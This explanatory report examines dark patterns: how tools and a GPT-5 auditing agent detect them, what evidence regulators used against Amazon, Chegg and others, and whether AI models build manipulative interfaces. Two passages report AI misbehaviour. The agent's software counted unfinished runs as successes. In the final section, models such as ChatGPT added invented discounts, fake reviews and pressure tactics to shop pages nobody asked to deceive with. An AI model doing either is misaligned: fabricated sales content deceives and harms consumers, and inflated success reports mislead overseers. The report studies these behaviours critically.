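Early tools searched the text of web pages. For *Dark Patterns at Scale*, Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019) sent a crawler, a program that visits websites automatically, to 11,286 English-language shopping sites. The crawler opened product pages, put items in the cart and tried to reach the checkout, saving the text as it went. Another program grouped similar pieces of text, and the researchers read through the groups looking for dark patterns. They found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 sites, about 11 per cent of those visited.

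More than half of these were low-stock messages and countdown timers. Only 31 were hard-to-cancel subscriptions, but the crawler never bought anything, so it never tried to cancel a subscription. Mathur and colleagues' examples of this pattern are written conditions, such as a line in a shop's terms that requires members to cancel by telephone. The crawler could have missed a shop with an eight-page online cancellation process. It also reached the checkout from only 66 of 100 test pages, and the researchers describe their total as a lower bound.

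The crawler checked the countdown timers every four hours for five days, which revealed deception that a single visit could not have shown. Of the 393 timers, 157 were deceptive because the offer remained available after the time ran out.

A tool that reads only text will usually miss a pale grey "decline" link beside a bright "accept" button. *AidUI* (Mansur, Salma and colleagues, 2023) presents a detector that analyses screenshots instead. It looks for telltale icons, matches the words on the screen against known phrases, and compares the brightness, size and position of neighbouring elements. On 501 screenshots, nearly half of them free of dark patterns, its precision was 0.66 and its recall 0.67. *Detecting Deceptive Dark Patterns in E-commerce Platforms* (2024) reports a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.77 for UIGuard, a similar tool for mobile apps that Chen, Sun and colleagues (2023)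 presented in *Unveiling the Tricks*. The two tools had different test sets, so these scores don't show which is better.

AidUI's recall also covers only the patterns it was built to find, so missing a case of any other pattern doesn't lower the score. Mansur and colleagues listed 27 patterns, chose ten that have distinctive signs on a single screen, and left those that involve several screens for later work.

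Judging screens one at a time seriously limits a detector's ability to find friction. It may find nothing wrong with a six-page cancellation process, even if the fourth page repeats a question from the second. *Deception by Design* (2026), a manual audit of a McDonald's self-ordering kiosk, followed the path of a hurried customer through 12 screens and found obstruction and other strategies recurring from one stage to the next. Software could compare all the screenshots from such a path, but someone or something has to go through the screens first. *From Exploration to Revelation* (2024) notes that earlier automated detectors still relied on people to explore the apps.

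Cookie notices are easier to check because they usually appear on the first page. *DarkDialogs* (Kirkman, Vaniea and Woods, 2023) looked for ten narrowly defined patterns in these notices and reported 99 per cent accuracy. The tool collected 2,417 notices from 10,992 websites.

### An agent that carries out the task

An AI agent can go through a process itself. Sun and colleagues gave one the same task as their human annotator. The agent controlled a web browser, using OpenAI's language model GPT-5 to read each page's code and screenshots and choose the next action. It entered placeholder details when a form required them to continue. Like any visitor, it could judge only the version of the site it received.

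The human labels used to score the agent were uncertain. Two annotators first judged 20 brokers independently, with a Cohen's kappa of only 51.9 per cent. After they discussed the borderline cases, kappa rose to 73.7 per cent on another 20. One of them then labelled the remaining 60 alone. When the agent disagreed with a label, a second person might sometimes have agreed with the agent.

The annotators found 14 patterns, and the researchers tested the agent on the eight that occurred at least 20 times. The six they dropped included forced registration and dead ends such as inactive links, so the study doesn't show how well the agent detects either.

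The researchers compared four sets of instructions, each of which added something to the one before:

| Instructions | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Task and definitions of the patterns | 61.0% | 60.1% |
| Adding the role of an auditor for a regulator | 49.9% | 73.3% |
| Adding example scenarios | 79.9% | 74.0% |
| Adding step-by-step reasoning to the examples | 88.0% | 74.4% |

Telling the agent that it was an auditor made it flag patterns more readily. It caught more real cases, but half of its flags were wrong. The examples then removed many of the false alarms and hardly changed the number of missed cases. The last improvement was small enough to be due to chance. In the final set-up, the agent's explanation matched the evidence for 98.5 per cent of the patterns it classified correctly.

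These scores may be somewhat inflated because many of the examples came from the same 100 brokers on which the researchers tested the agent. The researchers removed details that identified each company, but the examples still described the kinds of obstruction the agent would meet.

The averages also hide large differences between patterns. For added steps, precision was 95.2 per cent and recall 90.9 per cent. An extra field or repeated form is visible on the page, so the agent only has to notice it. For hidden information, recall was 40.5 per cent, meaning the agent missed about six cases in ten. In many of these cases, the site had styled a link to look like ordinary text or put the instructions in a section that opened only when clicked, so a screenshot of the closed section wouldn't show them.

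Privacy mazes, which scatter instructions over several places, caused the most false alarms. Precision was 61.5 per cent and recall was 72.7 per cent. Sun and colleagues suspect that details from earlier pages drop out of the model's working memory as the visit goes on, but they did not test this. If they are right, keeping a running list of the instructions found might improve detection more than a better definition of a maze would.

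The agent detected barriers such as excessive identity checks with a precision of 91.3 per cent and a recall of 85.7 per cent. This is better than one might expect, since detecting them can require judging whether a demand is proportionate, as with the shop that asks for a passport. However, the category also includes simpler problems, such as a broker that accepts requests through only one channel, and the examples indicated which demands the researchers considered excessive. The result therefore doesn't show that the agent could judge proportionality unaided.

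Models more capable than GPT-5 have since been released, but no published workflow audit appears to use one. *What You See Is Not What AI Gets* (2026) describes a system in which one agent carries out tasks while a second model checks every screenshot for deceptive patterns, but the second model is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is older than GPT-5. The choice of model can greatly affect detection. *DECEPTICON* (2025), which tests how dark patterns mislead web agents, also tested several models as detectors. Each detected a pattern at some point in at least 63 per cent of the tasks that contained one, but their accuracy at individual steps ranged from 32 to 71 per cent. A newer model might well retain more information from earlier pages or open more of the collapsed sections. It would help less with browser crashes and blocked pages, which caused about half of the failed runs in the data broker study.

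### When the agent gets stuck

The agent completed the task for 87 per cent of the 100 labelled brokers and 79 per cent of the other 356 when the researchers required it to report anything that had stopped it. Before they added this requirement, the agent's software had recorded success rates of 95 and 89 per cent, but some of the runs it counted as successes had ended halfway through a form.

Sun and colleagues then excluded the failed runs from every figure for accuracy and for how common the patterns were. This is reasonable for measuring how well the agent classifies what it has seen, but it is a problem for measuring friction, because friction may be what stopped the agent.

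The causes of failure varied in this respect:

| Cause | Share of failures | Could it also obstruct a person? |
|---|---|---|
| Browser crashes, timeouts and network faults | 26.7% | Usually not |
| Security barriers, such as CAPTCHAs | 25.8% | Sometimes |
| Forms the agent could not fully open | 24.4% | Often |
| No route to a request found | 10.1% | Often |
| Instructions in a format the agent could not use | 7.8% | Sometimes |
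| Errors in the agent's own planning | 5.1% | No |

The last column is a judgement, not a finding of the study. A CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from software, may stop an agent completely but delay a person by only ten seconds. But if the agent cannot find a way to make a request, a customer may not find one either. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that some of these cases could be hidden information or privacy mazes. They counted these cases as failures because the agent could not tell a badly designed site from a gap in its own instructions. They also told the agent not to classify CAPTCHAs or failed actions as dark patterns.

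Failed runs could have a large effect on the results. About 281 of the 356 brokers had successful runs, and the agent reported barriers in 48.6 per cent of these, or about 137. The share for all 356 would be 38 per cent if none of the 75 brokers with failed runs had barriers, and 60 per cent if all of them did. The published 95 per cent confidence interval is narrower, at 43 to 54 per cent, because it allows for chance but not for the missing brokers. The true figure is probably in the upper part of the 38 to 60 per cent range, since agents are more likely to fail on complicated processes.

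An auditor can narrow this range by having a person attempt every site where the agent failed. In this study, that would have required 75 more visits, fewer than the annotator had already made. Running the agent again would also help, because it ran only once per broker and some crashes might not have happened a second time.

### From flags to an estimate

An auditor who knows a detector's precision and recall can correct its raw count. Suppose an agent with the best overall scores in the study raises 100 flags. At a precision of 88.0 per cent, 88 of them are right. Those 88 are only 74.4 per cent of the real cases, so the total is 88 ÷ 0.744, or about 118. In general:

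estimated cases = flags × precision ÷ recall

The agent in this example raised 12 false alarms and missed about 30 cases, so its raw count was 18 too low.

The correction works best when it uses the scores for one pattern at a time. In the deployment to 356 brokers, the agent flagged hidden information at 21.1 per cent of the sites it completed and privacy mazes at 20.1 per cent, so the two patterns look about equally common. Correcting each rate with that pattern's own precision and recall raises the estimate for hidden information to about 44 per cent and lowers the one for mazes to about 17 per cent. Sun and colleagues suggest that their counts of ambiguous and scattered instructions are generally too low, but the count for mazes seems more likely to be too high, because precision for that pattern was lower than recall.

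These estimates are rough. The published percentages for hidden information imply that the agent caught 17 of 42 cases, so its true recall could be anywhere from about 27 to 56 per cent. With that range, the corrected figure of 44 per cent could be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds, even before allowing for uncertainty about precision.

A more basic problem arises when an auditor takes a detector from sites where a pattern is common to sites where it is rare. Suppose a detector catches 75 per cent of real cases and wrongly flags 5.5 per cent of clean sites. Here is how it would perform on two groups of 1,000 sites:

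| | Pattern common | Pattern rare |
|---|---|---|
| Sites with the pattern | 400 | 40 |
| Correct flags | 300 | 30 |
| False alarms | 33 | 53 |
| Precision | 90% | 36% |

The detector is the same, but in the second group there are many more clean sites to flag by mistake and far fewer real cases to find. An auditor who applied the 90 per cent precision from the first group to the 83 flags in the second would estimate about 100 cases when there are only 40. A safer method uses the false alarm rate, the share of clean sites that the detector flags:

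true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false alarm rate)

For the second group this gives (0.083 − 0.055) ÷ (0.75 − 0.055), or about 4 per cent, which is correct. The method works only if recall and the false alarm rate stay the same, and they may not if the auditor moves from data requests to subscription cancellations, or to interfaces that AI has written. The only real check is to label a random sample of the new sites by hand, including some that the detector passed, because the flagged sites don't include the cases it missed.

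### What regulators can use

A corrected total shows how common a pattern is, but a regulator has to bring a case against a particular company. For *What I'm Interested in is Something that Violates the Law*, Rossi and Parkin (2026) interviewed nine people who work in or alongside regulators in the European Union. Most already used software to collect or analyse evidence, but they saw little use for detectors that look for many kinds of dark pattern at once.

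One reason is that a dark pattern is not a legal category. An official who learns that a website contains a "privacy maze" still has to work out which legal duty the company has broken, and most detectors don't help with this. Cookie notices are again an exception. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that a box ticked in advance doesn't count as consent, so software that finds such a box has found a likely violation. Rossi and Parkin judged that only the tools for cookie notices could help regulators establish violations as well as look for suspected ones, and even there a person has to confirm each result.

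Regulators also need evidence that will survive a challenge in court. They must be able to show when and how they captured a page, and let the company's lawyers examine every step from the screenshot to the conclusion. Many academic tools don't record when they collect a page. Some tools use commercial language models, which outsiders cannot inspect, and sending case files to these models may breach confidentiality. The interviewees disagreed about how serious this is. One said that a language model had found more possible dark patterns than the agency's own staff, and that many of its suggestions were worth considering. Another was reluctant to accept any such output without checking it. The interviews took place in early 2025, so they don't cover more recent models.

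The data broker agent meets some of these requirements. It saved video, screenshots and page code. For each pattern it flagged, it gave the page's URL and the exact words it relied on, so an official could check the flag without repeating the whole visit. But it ran on a commercial model, and Sun and colleagues did not test whether a second run would produce the same flags. They present their results as descriptions of interfaces, not as findings that any broker broke the law.

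Some of the evidence is outside the interface. Checking a claim that only two items are left, for example, requires the company's stock records, which investigators obtain through formal requests or unannounced inspections.

Finding more suspects would not necessarily lead to more cases, because regulators have few staff. One official told Rossi and Parkin that regulators "cannot fine 30,000 businesses even in 100 years". Agencies therefore tend to run campaigns against one practice or sector, so a tool that reliably finds one clear violation is more useful to them than one that finds weak signs of twenty.

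Both studies conclude that software can help regulators decide where to look first. At about $0.52 per broker, the agent could go through all 456 for less than $240. It could also return later to see whether a company had kept its promises. One interviewee worried that companies might restore an old design after a year.

When officials check every flag before acting, a false alarm takes some of their time, but nobody reviews a case that the tool misses. Recall therefore matters more than precision at this stage, and the agent scored lower on recall. One official also warned that regulators, whom the law requires to be impartial, might pursue certain practices simply because tools for detecting them are easier to build. The agent caught about 91 per cent of the brokers that added steps and 40 per cent of those that hid information, so a regulator who investigated only the flagged sites would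 be more than twice as likely to catch a company that added steps as one that hid information.

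## What have regulators proved, and what evidence did it take?

Regulators have obtained billions of dollars from companies over manipulative friction, but few of the best-known cases produced a court ruling on the friction itself. Most US cases end in a settlement. The company pays and changes its interface, usually without admitting that it broke the law. The Amazon Prime case ended this way, so no court decided whether the cancellation process was legal. European authorities have issued formal decisions in several cases, especially about consent notices.

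A court's finding carries more weight than a complaint, which contains one side's allegations. If the case settles early, nobody tests those allegations at trial. Internal emails quoted in a complaint are usually genuine, but the agency chose them, and the company may not have had a chance to explain the context.

### The US legal tests

The FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their decision. Under the test set out in the FTC's Prime complaint, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

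If a company truthfully tells customers that they can cancel only by telephone, the rule probably isn't deceptive, so the FTC would have to show that it is unfair. The company could reply that customers can avoid the injury by calling. The FTC would then need evidence of what happens when they call, such as how long they wait and how many give up.

The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA) of 2010 addresses subscriptions more directly. It applies when a company sells something online and treats the customer's silence as agreement to pay, as with automatic renewal. The seller must clearly disclose the important terms before obtaining the customer's billing information, get express informed consent before charging, and provide "simple mechanisms" for stopping the charges. The FTC doesn't have to show that anyone meant to trap customers, but the statute doesn't define "simple". ROSCA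 also doesn't cover deleting a free account or refusing to share data, so the agency has to rely on deception or unfairness in those cases.

Knowledge matters more when the FTC seeks money. To obtain a civil penalty, which is a fine on top of any refunds, it must show that the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unlawful. To hold executives personally liable, it must show that they took part in the practice or had authority over it, and that they knew about the problem, were recklessly indifferent to it, or deliberately avoided finding out. Internal documents are the obvious place to look for this proof.

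### What the judge decided about Prime

On 17 September 2025, six days before the trial opened, Judge John Chun ruled on the questions that he thought no reasonable jury could answer differently. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order* (2025) left most of the case to the jury:

| Question | Ruling |
|---|---|
| Does ROSCA apply to Prime? | Yes |
| Did Amazon obtain billing details before disclosing Prime's terms? | Yes, in violation of ROSCA |
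| Were the terms clear and conspicuous? | For the jury |
| Did customers give express informed consent? | For the jury |
| Did Amazon provide a simple way to cancel? | For the jury |
| Would the executives Neil Lindsay and Jamil Ghani be personally liable for Amazon's violations? | Yes |
| Would a third executive, Russell Grandinetti, be liable? | For the jury |
| Is ROSCA too vague to enforce? | No |

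The judge found only one violation before trial, which was that Amazon collected customers' payment details before disclosing Prime's terms. Screenshots showed that the payment page came before the page with the terms. Amazon argued that it disclosed the terms before customers agreed to let it use those details for Prime, but the statute requires disclosure before a company obtains the details. An outside auditor with a test account could have produced the same proof.

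The judge adopted Amazon's definition of "simple" as "readily understood or performed" and found that the evidence could support either side on whether the Iliad process met it.

The FTC pointed out that the "End Membership" button did not end the membership, and that members then had to confirm three times that they wanted to leave. It also had evidence that many people who failed to finish cancelling used no Prime benefits for the next 90 days. These members had typically left the process by doing something like going to another page, rather than by clicking a button to keep their membership. This is much better evidence than a count of clicks, because people who had decided to stay would probably have clicked "keep" or continued using the service.

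Amazon had empirical evidence that customers could find, understand and complete the process. It also had evidence that other digital subscriptions worked in much the same way, so customers would be familiar with the features, which may make the process easier to understand but doesn't shorten it.

The two sides also disagreed about the other ways to cancel, which included telephone, online chat and email. Amazon argued that the law doesn't require every method to be simple as long as some are. The FTC replied that members very rarely used these alternatives. The judge considered that relevant, because customers cannot readily understand a method they don't know exists. An easy way to cancel may not satisfy the law if hardly any customers find it.

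The difference between two clicks to join and six to cancel would be weak evidence by itself, but the case that reached the judge also included the misleading button, the inactive members and a large number of internal documents. The think tank ITIF (2023) had called the complaint "weak tea" and said that the difference in clicks was its main evidence.

### What Amazon's documents and tests showed

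The most detailed experiments in the complaint concern joining Prime. In 2018, Amazon tested clearer sign-up pages on a small share of US customers in a project called Lucent. It changed the button that started a membership from "Get FREE two-day shipping" to "Start your 30-day FREE trial", shortened the link for declining to "No Thanks", and stated the price and automatic renewal outside the small print.

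The public complaint redacts the size of the effects, but the FTC alleged that sign-ups fell and that the Prime division then stopped the project. Amazon judged that division largely by its subscriber count. It judged the design team that wanted the changes partly by how many customer "frustrations" it removed. At a meeting that September, the main question was how many sign-ups Amazon was willing to lose to prevent unintended ones.

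The design team took the problem to Grandinetti in June 2019. According to the complaint, he told the Prime division to improve the process "while not hurting signups". In September 2020 Amazon introduced clearer pages across the United States. Subscriptions fell, the division was going to miss its financial goals, and by the end of the year Lindsay and Ghani had decided to restore the old version permanently.

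Some of the fall in sign-ups may have come from people who found "free shipping" more appealing than "free trial", rather than from people who would have joined by accident. But Amazon also surveyed people who cancelled, and the judge noted that many said they had signed up unintentionally. Together with the tests, this is strong evidence that the wording enrolled people who didn't want Prime.

An internal Amazon memorandum from 2020 criticised how the company ran such experiments. Amazon had compared each clearer page with the existing one by its effect on sign-ups. When the existing page is misleading, this method counts every accidental subscription that a clearer page prevents as a loss. The memorandum proposed considering customers' trust as well.

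The complaint describes no comparable experiment on Iliad, so the public record doesn't show how many more members would have canceled if the process had taken one page. The evidence about cancellation instead concerns Iliad's purpose and the trouble members had with it. The court cited a document that gave Iliad's goal as improving Amazon's ability "to retain members who attempt to cancel". A November 2019 memorandum reported that customers struggled with how, where and when to cancel. In December 2020 an employee group told Ghani that some members had trouble finding the process and that others left it early because they wrongly believed they had finished.

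Amazon also knew of at least one simple improvement. In 2021, after the European Commission raised concerns, it changed the label on the "Cancel My Benefits" button to "Continue to Cancel", so that people would not expect the first click to end their membership. It did not make the same change in the United States until October 2022. A company can hardly argue that a clearer label is impractical when its customers elsewhere already have it.

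Another memorandum from early 2021 contained the question "How easy should we make it to cancel Prime?" One option was to simplify the process for some customers while "taking others through a longer path". Lindsay and Ghani made no changes at that point, according to the FTC.

The two executives testified that they had not meant to violate ROSCA. The judge gave this little weight because Amazon itself had named them among the people most responsible for enrolment and cancellation, and because they had repeatedly received reports of customers' problems. The evidence against Grandinetti was more mixed, since the Prime division did not report directly to him until 2021 and about 30,000 people worked under him.

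### How the FTC obtained the documents

The FTC first demanded information from Amazon in March 2021. It alleges that Amazon proposed search terms and a list of eight employees whose files it would search, out of about 500 who might have relevant material. A year later Amazon had handed over fewer than 9,000 documents. On 14 March 2022 Business Insider published leaked information about Prime's sign-up and cancellation processes, and the FTC realised how much it had not received. The FTC concedes in its complaint that without the article it might never have discovered the gaps.

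The FTC also accused Amazon of marking documents as confidential legal advice when they contained none. One employee wrote that "clarity" was a "privileged and confidential" topic. No court ruled on whether Amazon had deliberately obstructed the investigation, but the judge found enough evidence for that dispute to continue. The evidence included signs that Amazon knew which employees were likely to have relevant documents and did not initially tell the agency.

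The delay could have reduced customers' refunds. The FTC sued in June 2023, and a three-year time limit applied to the refunds it could seek. Unless a court extended the limit, the agency could recover nothing for harm before June 2020, although Amazon's Iliad cancellation process began in 2016. The FTC argued for an extension on the grounds that Amazon had held up the investigation, but the case settled before the court decided.

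### The settlement

Amazon settled on 25 September 2025, two days after the trial opened. Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025) reports that neither the company nor its executives admitted guilt. The settlement covers Lindsay and Ghani. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion Over Prime Subscriptions* reports that the case against Grandinetti was dismissed and that the settlement's terms last ten years.

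Amazon agreed to a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. The FTC estimated that unwanted enrolment or delayed cancellation had affected 35 million people, so the refunds average about $43 each. The total is large for a consumer case, but it equals only about five weeks of Prime subscription fees, which bring in $25 billion a year according to the complaint. The FTC traced the practices back as far as 2014.

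The settlement also requires a clear button for declining Prime and clear disclosure of its terms. Members must be able to cancel by the same method they used to join, and the process cannot be "difficult, costly, or time-consuming", though someone will still have to decide how many pages make it difficult. An independent supervisor monitors the refunds.

Amazon shortened Iliad, its Prime cancellation process, to two pages in the United States in spring 2023, shortly before the FTC sued. According to the complaint, cancelling from the home page still took at least five clicks on a computer and six on a phone. The shorter process came about seven years after Iliad launched, and the settlement came about nine years after.

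### The click-to-cancel rule

The FTC had tried to replace "simple" with a more precise standard. In October 2024 it adopted the "click-to-cancel" rule, which would have required companies to make cancelling at least as easy as signing up and available through the same medium. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in July 2025, a few days before its main provisions were due to take effect, because the FTC had skipped a preliminary analysis of costs and alternatives. The law requires that analysis for rules with an annual economic effect above $100 million. The court did not rule the standard itself unlawful.

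ROSCA still applies without the click-to-cancel rule. Amazon had argued that the broader definition the FTC adopted in the 2024 rule showed that the older law did not cover Prime. Judge Chun replied that Amazon had not explained how a 2024 rule could change the meaning of a 2010 statute. The Amazon settlement, which the law firm Proskauer covers in *Beyond the Click-to-Cancel Rule* (2025), has terms that resemble the rule, but they bind only Amazon. Against any other company, the FTC has to argue again about what "simple" means.

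Consumer groups petitioned the FTC to restore the rule, and in early 2026 the agency began the long process of writing a new one. Cities and states can act sooner. In January 2026 New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, ordered the city's consumer agency to pursue subscription traps, and the city took up its own subscription rules that year. Britain is also preparing rules that would require reminders and make cancellation easier. Tech Times UK's *Grok Sued for $100 Million Over 9-Step Subscription Cancelation* (2026) reports that they could apply to contracts that begin in 2027.

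Companies may respond to a local rule by improving the process for everyone, but they don't have to. Amazon began a project to shorten Iliad for the European Union in 2021 and kept the long version in the United States for about two more years.

### Other US cases

Two other companies' internal messages resemble Amazon's. Epic Games, which makes the video game Fortnite, agreed in December 2022 to pay $245 million in refunds over unwanted purchases. The FTC alleged that Epic acted unfairly by letting a single button press charge a player and by locking the accounts of customers who disputed charges with their card companies. According to the complaint, a designer put the refund option where players were unlikely to notice it, then reported that no player had found it in the latest round of user testing. A superior told him to leave it there. Few companies leave such direct evidence that users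 couldn't find an option and that the company accepted this.

Chegg sells study aids to students by subscription. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025) describes a cancellation link that appeared only after the customer opened the account page and then the "Orders" tab. Until about September 2024, subscribers to its main service who clicked the link went through four more pages: a discount offer, an offer to pause the subscription, a required survey, and a list of the benefits they would lose. Until about January 2023, people using a phone's web browser had to switch to a computer to cancel.

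Chegg's managers had discussed the difficulty of cancelling for years. In January 2021 a team named "cancellation friction" as a probable reason so many subscribers were contacting customer service, but management did not adopt a recommendation to make the link more visible. When the executive who later became chief executive had the survey made compulsory, he wrote that there should be "some pain involved" because people were cancelling. Three years later a vice president told other managers that the friction produced cases that looked like "saves" but were confused users. This message is valuable evidence because a simple A/B test could not have shown that those users were confused.

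According to the complaint, Chegg had also charged nearly 200,000 people since October 2020 after they had asked to cancel, which is hard to explain as persuasion. The company settled for $7.5 million in September 2025.

Regulators can succeed with evidence of what a company does, even without a revealing email. Vonage, an internet telephone company, let people sign up online but, from 2017, made them speak to an agent by phone to cancel. The FTC alleged that it also made the number hard to find, reduced the line's hours and failed to make promised return calls. In November 2022, Vonage agreed to pay $100 million in refunds. A workflow audit could document most of this, although the auditor would have to call repeatedly at different times of day.

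Staffing figures can reveal friction that a website hides. In November 2026, the online clothes retailer Shein agreed to pay $100 million over several alleged practices, including false shipping promises and suppressed reviews. According to CBS News' *Shein to pay $100 million to settle federal claims*, the FTC said Shein had only five representatives to answer calls from American customers, while it shipped roughly a million packages to the country every day. If one package in a thousand led to a call, each representative would receive 200 calls a day and have less than two and a half minutes for each in an eight-hour shift. Shein may have handled many complaints in other ways, such as online chat, so the staffing figure alone doesn't show how many customers failed to get help.

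The FTC's case against Genesis Tech is at an earlier stage. In June 2026 the agency sued the company, related businesses and eight individuals over a group of apps that included fitness plans and document tools. PYMNTS's *FTC Widens Subscription Crackdown With Sweeping Complaint Against Genesis Tech* (2026) describes an alleged pattern of a quiz or cheap trial, hidden renewal terms, unexpected charges and a difficult cancellation. A federal court issued a temporary order halting the operation. This order can stop harm quickly, but it is not a final finding that the company broke the law.

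Customers can also sue. Devin Rose, a subscriber to SuperGrok, the paid version of xAI's chatbot, alleges that cancelling took at least nine steps across at least seven screens. He says xAI charged him $30 in each of three months after he tried to cancel. In October 2026 a California judge refused to send the case to private arbitration because Rose had not received clear enough notice of the terms requiring it. The judge did not rule on the cancellation process. As Tech Times UK points out, xAI's cancellation instructions vary with where a customer subscribed, so the court may have to examine several processes.

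### European decisions

The consent notice cases needed much less evidence. In December 2021 France's data protection authority, the CNIL, fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million because visitors could accept tracking cookies with one click but needed several to refuse them. It gave each company three months to make refusing as easy as accepting, or face further fines of €100,000 for each day of delay.

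The CNIL had already told websites that refusing cookies had to be as easy as accepting them, and given them until the end of March 2021 to comply. It could therefore prove the central violation by visiting the sites and comparing the two choices. The fines came about nine months after the deadline. An asymmetry ratio is rarely decisive on its own, but it worked here because the law required the two actions being compared to be equally easy.

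In 2019, the EU Court of Justice ruled on pre-ticked boxes in a case about an online lottery that the German company Planet49 ran in 2013. The facts were simple, but settling the legal question took six years. Later regulators could rely on the ruling without arguing the question again.

In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million, in its first decision that a company had broken the Digital Services Act. The best-known finding was that X's blue checkmark deceived users, who might take it as proof of identity even though anyone could pay for one. Two other findings concerned friction, which affected people who might audit the company. The Commission found that delays and other barriers made X's public database of advertisements hard to use, and that X put unnecessary obstacles in the way of researchers who wanted public data.

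### Evidence and delay

The last column below shows the time from the start of the conduct to the first ruling, fine or settlement. For Google, Facebook and X, the time starts on the date the relevant duty took effect.

| Case | Friction | Main public evidence | Outcome | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planet49 | Consent box ticked in advance | The page itself | Court ruling, 2019 | 6 |
| Google and Facebook | More clicks to refuse cookies than to accept | Comparison of the two choices | Fines of €150m and €60m, 2021 | Under 1 |
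| Vonage | Cancellation only by telephone | The process and complaints | $100m settlement, 2022 | About 5 |
| Epic Games | Refund option hard to find | Internal messages and user tests | $245m settlement, 2022 | About 5 |
| Amazon | Long cancellation process | Screenshots, usage data, internal documents | $2.5bn settlement, 2025; no ruling on the process | 9 |
| Chegg | Hidden link and added pages | Internal messages and billing records | $7.5m settlement, 2025 | About 5 |
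| X | Barriers to advertising and research data | The service and its access procedures | €120m fine, 2025 | About 2 |
| Genesis Tech | Difficult cancellation | Allegations so far | Temporary court order, 2026 | Unclear |
| Shein | Very few staff to take calls | Staff numbers | $100m settlement, 2026 | Unclear |
| SuperGrok | Nine steps to cancel | A customer's allegations | Pending | None yet |

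Each amount covers all the conduct in its case, not only the friction. For example, Amazon's settlement also covers unwanted enrolment, and X's fine includes the checkmark.

Internal documents are most prominent when the law is vague or the agency wants penalties. The FTC needed them to show what Amazon's executives knew, and they helped it argue that Iliad was not simple. They added little to the proof that Amazon took billing details too early or that Google made refusing harder than accepting, because in those cases the law specified something anyone could observe on the screen. A more specific law can therefore reduce the need for internal documents, though companies may then look for obstacles it doesn't mention.

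### Which cases reach the public record

Internal documents acknowledging manipulation are probably more common in successful cases than among manipulative companies generally. Suppose 100 companies obstruct cancellation and 20 of them have emails acknowledging it. Regulators obtain settlements from 10 of those 20, but from only 5 of the other 80 because the evidence is weaker. Two-thirds of the settlements would then involve such emails, although only a fifth of the companies had any. Someone who read only the settled cases would conclude that most companies knew they were obstructing cancellation.

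The Amazon documents exist partly because designers and researchers argued with the Prime division for years and put their objections in writing. The leak to Business Insider was also a matter of luck. Investigators will find less evidence at a company where nobody objects, or where staff discuss such matters only by phone.

Complaints create another bias because regulators may hear from people who notice a charge and fail to stop it, but not from people who never notice it. One Amazon memorandum acknowledged that customers who had joined Prime unknowingly could go through several billing cycles without using it. Customers may also rarely complain about friction that they mistake for their own confusion. Several Chegg customers thought they had cancelled until they saw another charge.

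Settlements and arbitration keep much of what investigators and customers find from being tested in court or made public. If Amazon had not settled during its trial, a jury might have decided whether a four-page, six-click process was simple, and other companies would have had an example to compare their own processes with. If xAI had moved Rose's claim to arbitration, the evidence about the nine steps would probably have stayed private.

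## Do AI models build manipulative interfaces without being asked?

Language models often put deceptive designs into the shop pages they write, even when nobody asks for them. But most of the designs researchers have found are visual pressure and sales tricks, and there is much less evidence about friction.

### A shoe shop made with ChatGPT

In *Create a Fear of Missing Out*, Krauß, McGill and colleagues (2024) had 20 people with some programming knowledge use ChatGPT to build pages for an invented shoe shop. Ten made a product page and ten a checkout page with a newsletter sign-up. Each participant then asked ChatGPT for two rounds of changes so that more visitors would buy the shop's own shoe or subscribe. Participants had to state the goal and leave the design to ChatGPT. The researchers excluded people who named a specific element, such as a button, or used words such as "force".

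Only 6 of the 20 first versions contained a deceptive design. After the two rounds of changes, all 20 did, with an average of five per page and a maximum of nine. ChatGPT had added made-up discounts, customer reviews and limited-time offers. It urged caution in only one conversation, where it suggested pre-ticking the newsletter box but doing so "carefully to avoid negative reactions". When the researchers gave five participants' prompts to two other models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced two to six deceptive designs per page and Gemini 1.5 Flash produced zero to two.

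The study had no comparison group in which ChatGPT was asked for changes without a sales goal, so some of the increase may have come from adding more material to each page. The standard for a neutral prompt was also loose, since it allowed a request to make people "more tempted to sign up". The shop didn't exist, so ChatGPT had to invent any review or discount it put on the pages, although it could have left a clearly marked gap instead.

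### The effect of business goals

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden Darkness in LLM-Generated Designs*, had four models write 312 components for online shop pages, such as search bars and discount offers. Designers found at least one dark pattern in 37 per cent of them. The share was 40.4 per cent when the prompt mentioned business goals and 36.5 per cent when it mentioned no goals, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

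The same group's later audit, *Deception at Scale*, found deceptive designs in 55.8 per cent of 1,080 components. Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4.1, Grok 3 Beta and Gemini 2.5 Pro each write 15 types of component, six times under each of three sets of instructions, and explain their design choices. Designers then labelled the results by hand.

| Goals in the prompt | Components with a deceptive design |
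|---|---|
| User-centred | 168 of 360 (46.7%) |
| None | 189 of 360 (52.5%) |
| Business | 246 of 360 (68.3%) |

Business goals raised the share by 15.8 percentage points, far more than chance would explain. User-centred goals lowered it by 5.8 points, which could be chance. The earlier audit had only 104 components for each set of instructions, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for its business effect is wide, from about −9 to +17 points, and doesn't contradict the 15.8-point increase.

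### How much of it was friction?

The labellers flagged 59 of the 72 membership cancellation screens (81.9 per cent) as deceptive, but not always for obstructing cancellation. They recorded obstruction only 37 times in the whole audit, among 887 uses of the five strategies, so even if all 37 were on cancellation screens, at least 22 of the 59 were flagged for something else. In the earlier audit, the cancellation screens had features such as a bright "Keep Membership" button or a discount for staying. These may sway a member, but they are much milder than Prime's four-page process.

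Business goals hardly increased obstruction either. The labellers counted 210 more deceptive designs with business goals than without them, but 206 of these were interface interference or social engineering. The other three strategies, including obstruction, had a net increase of four between them.

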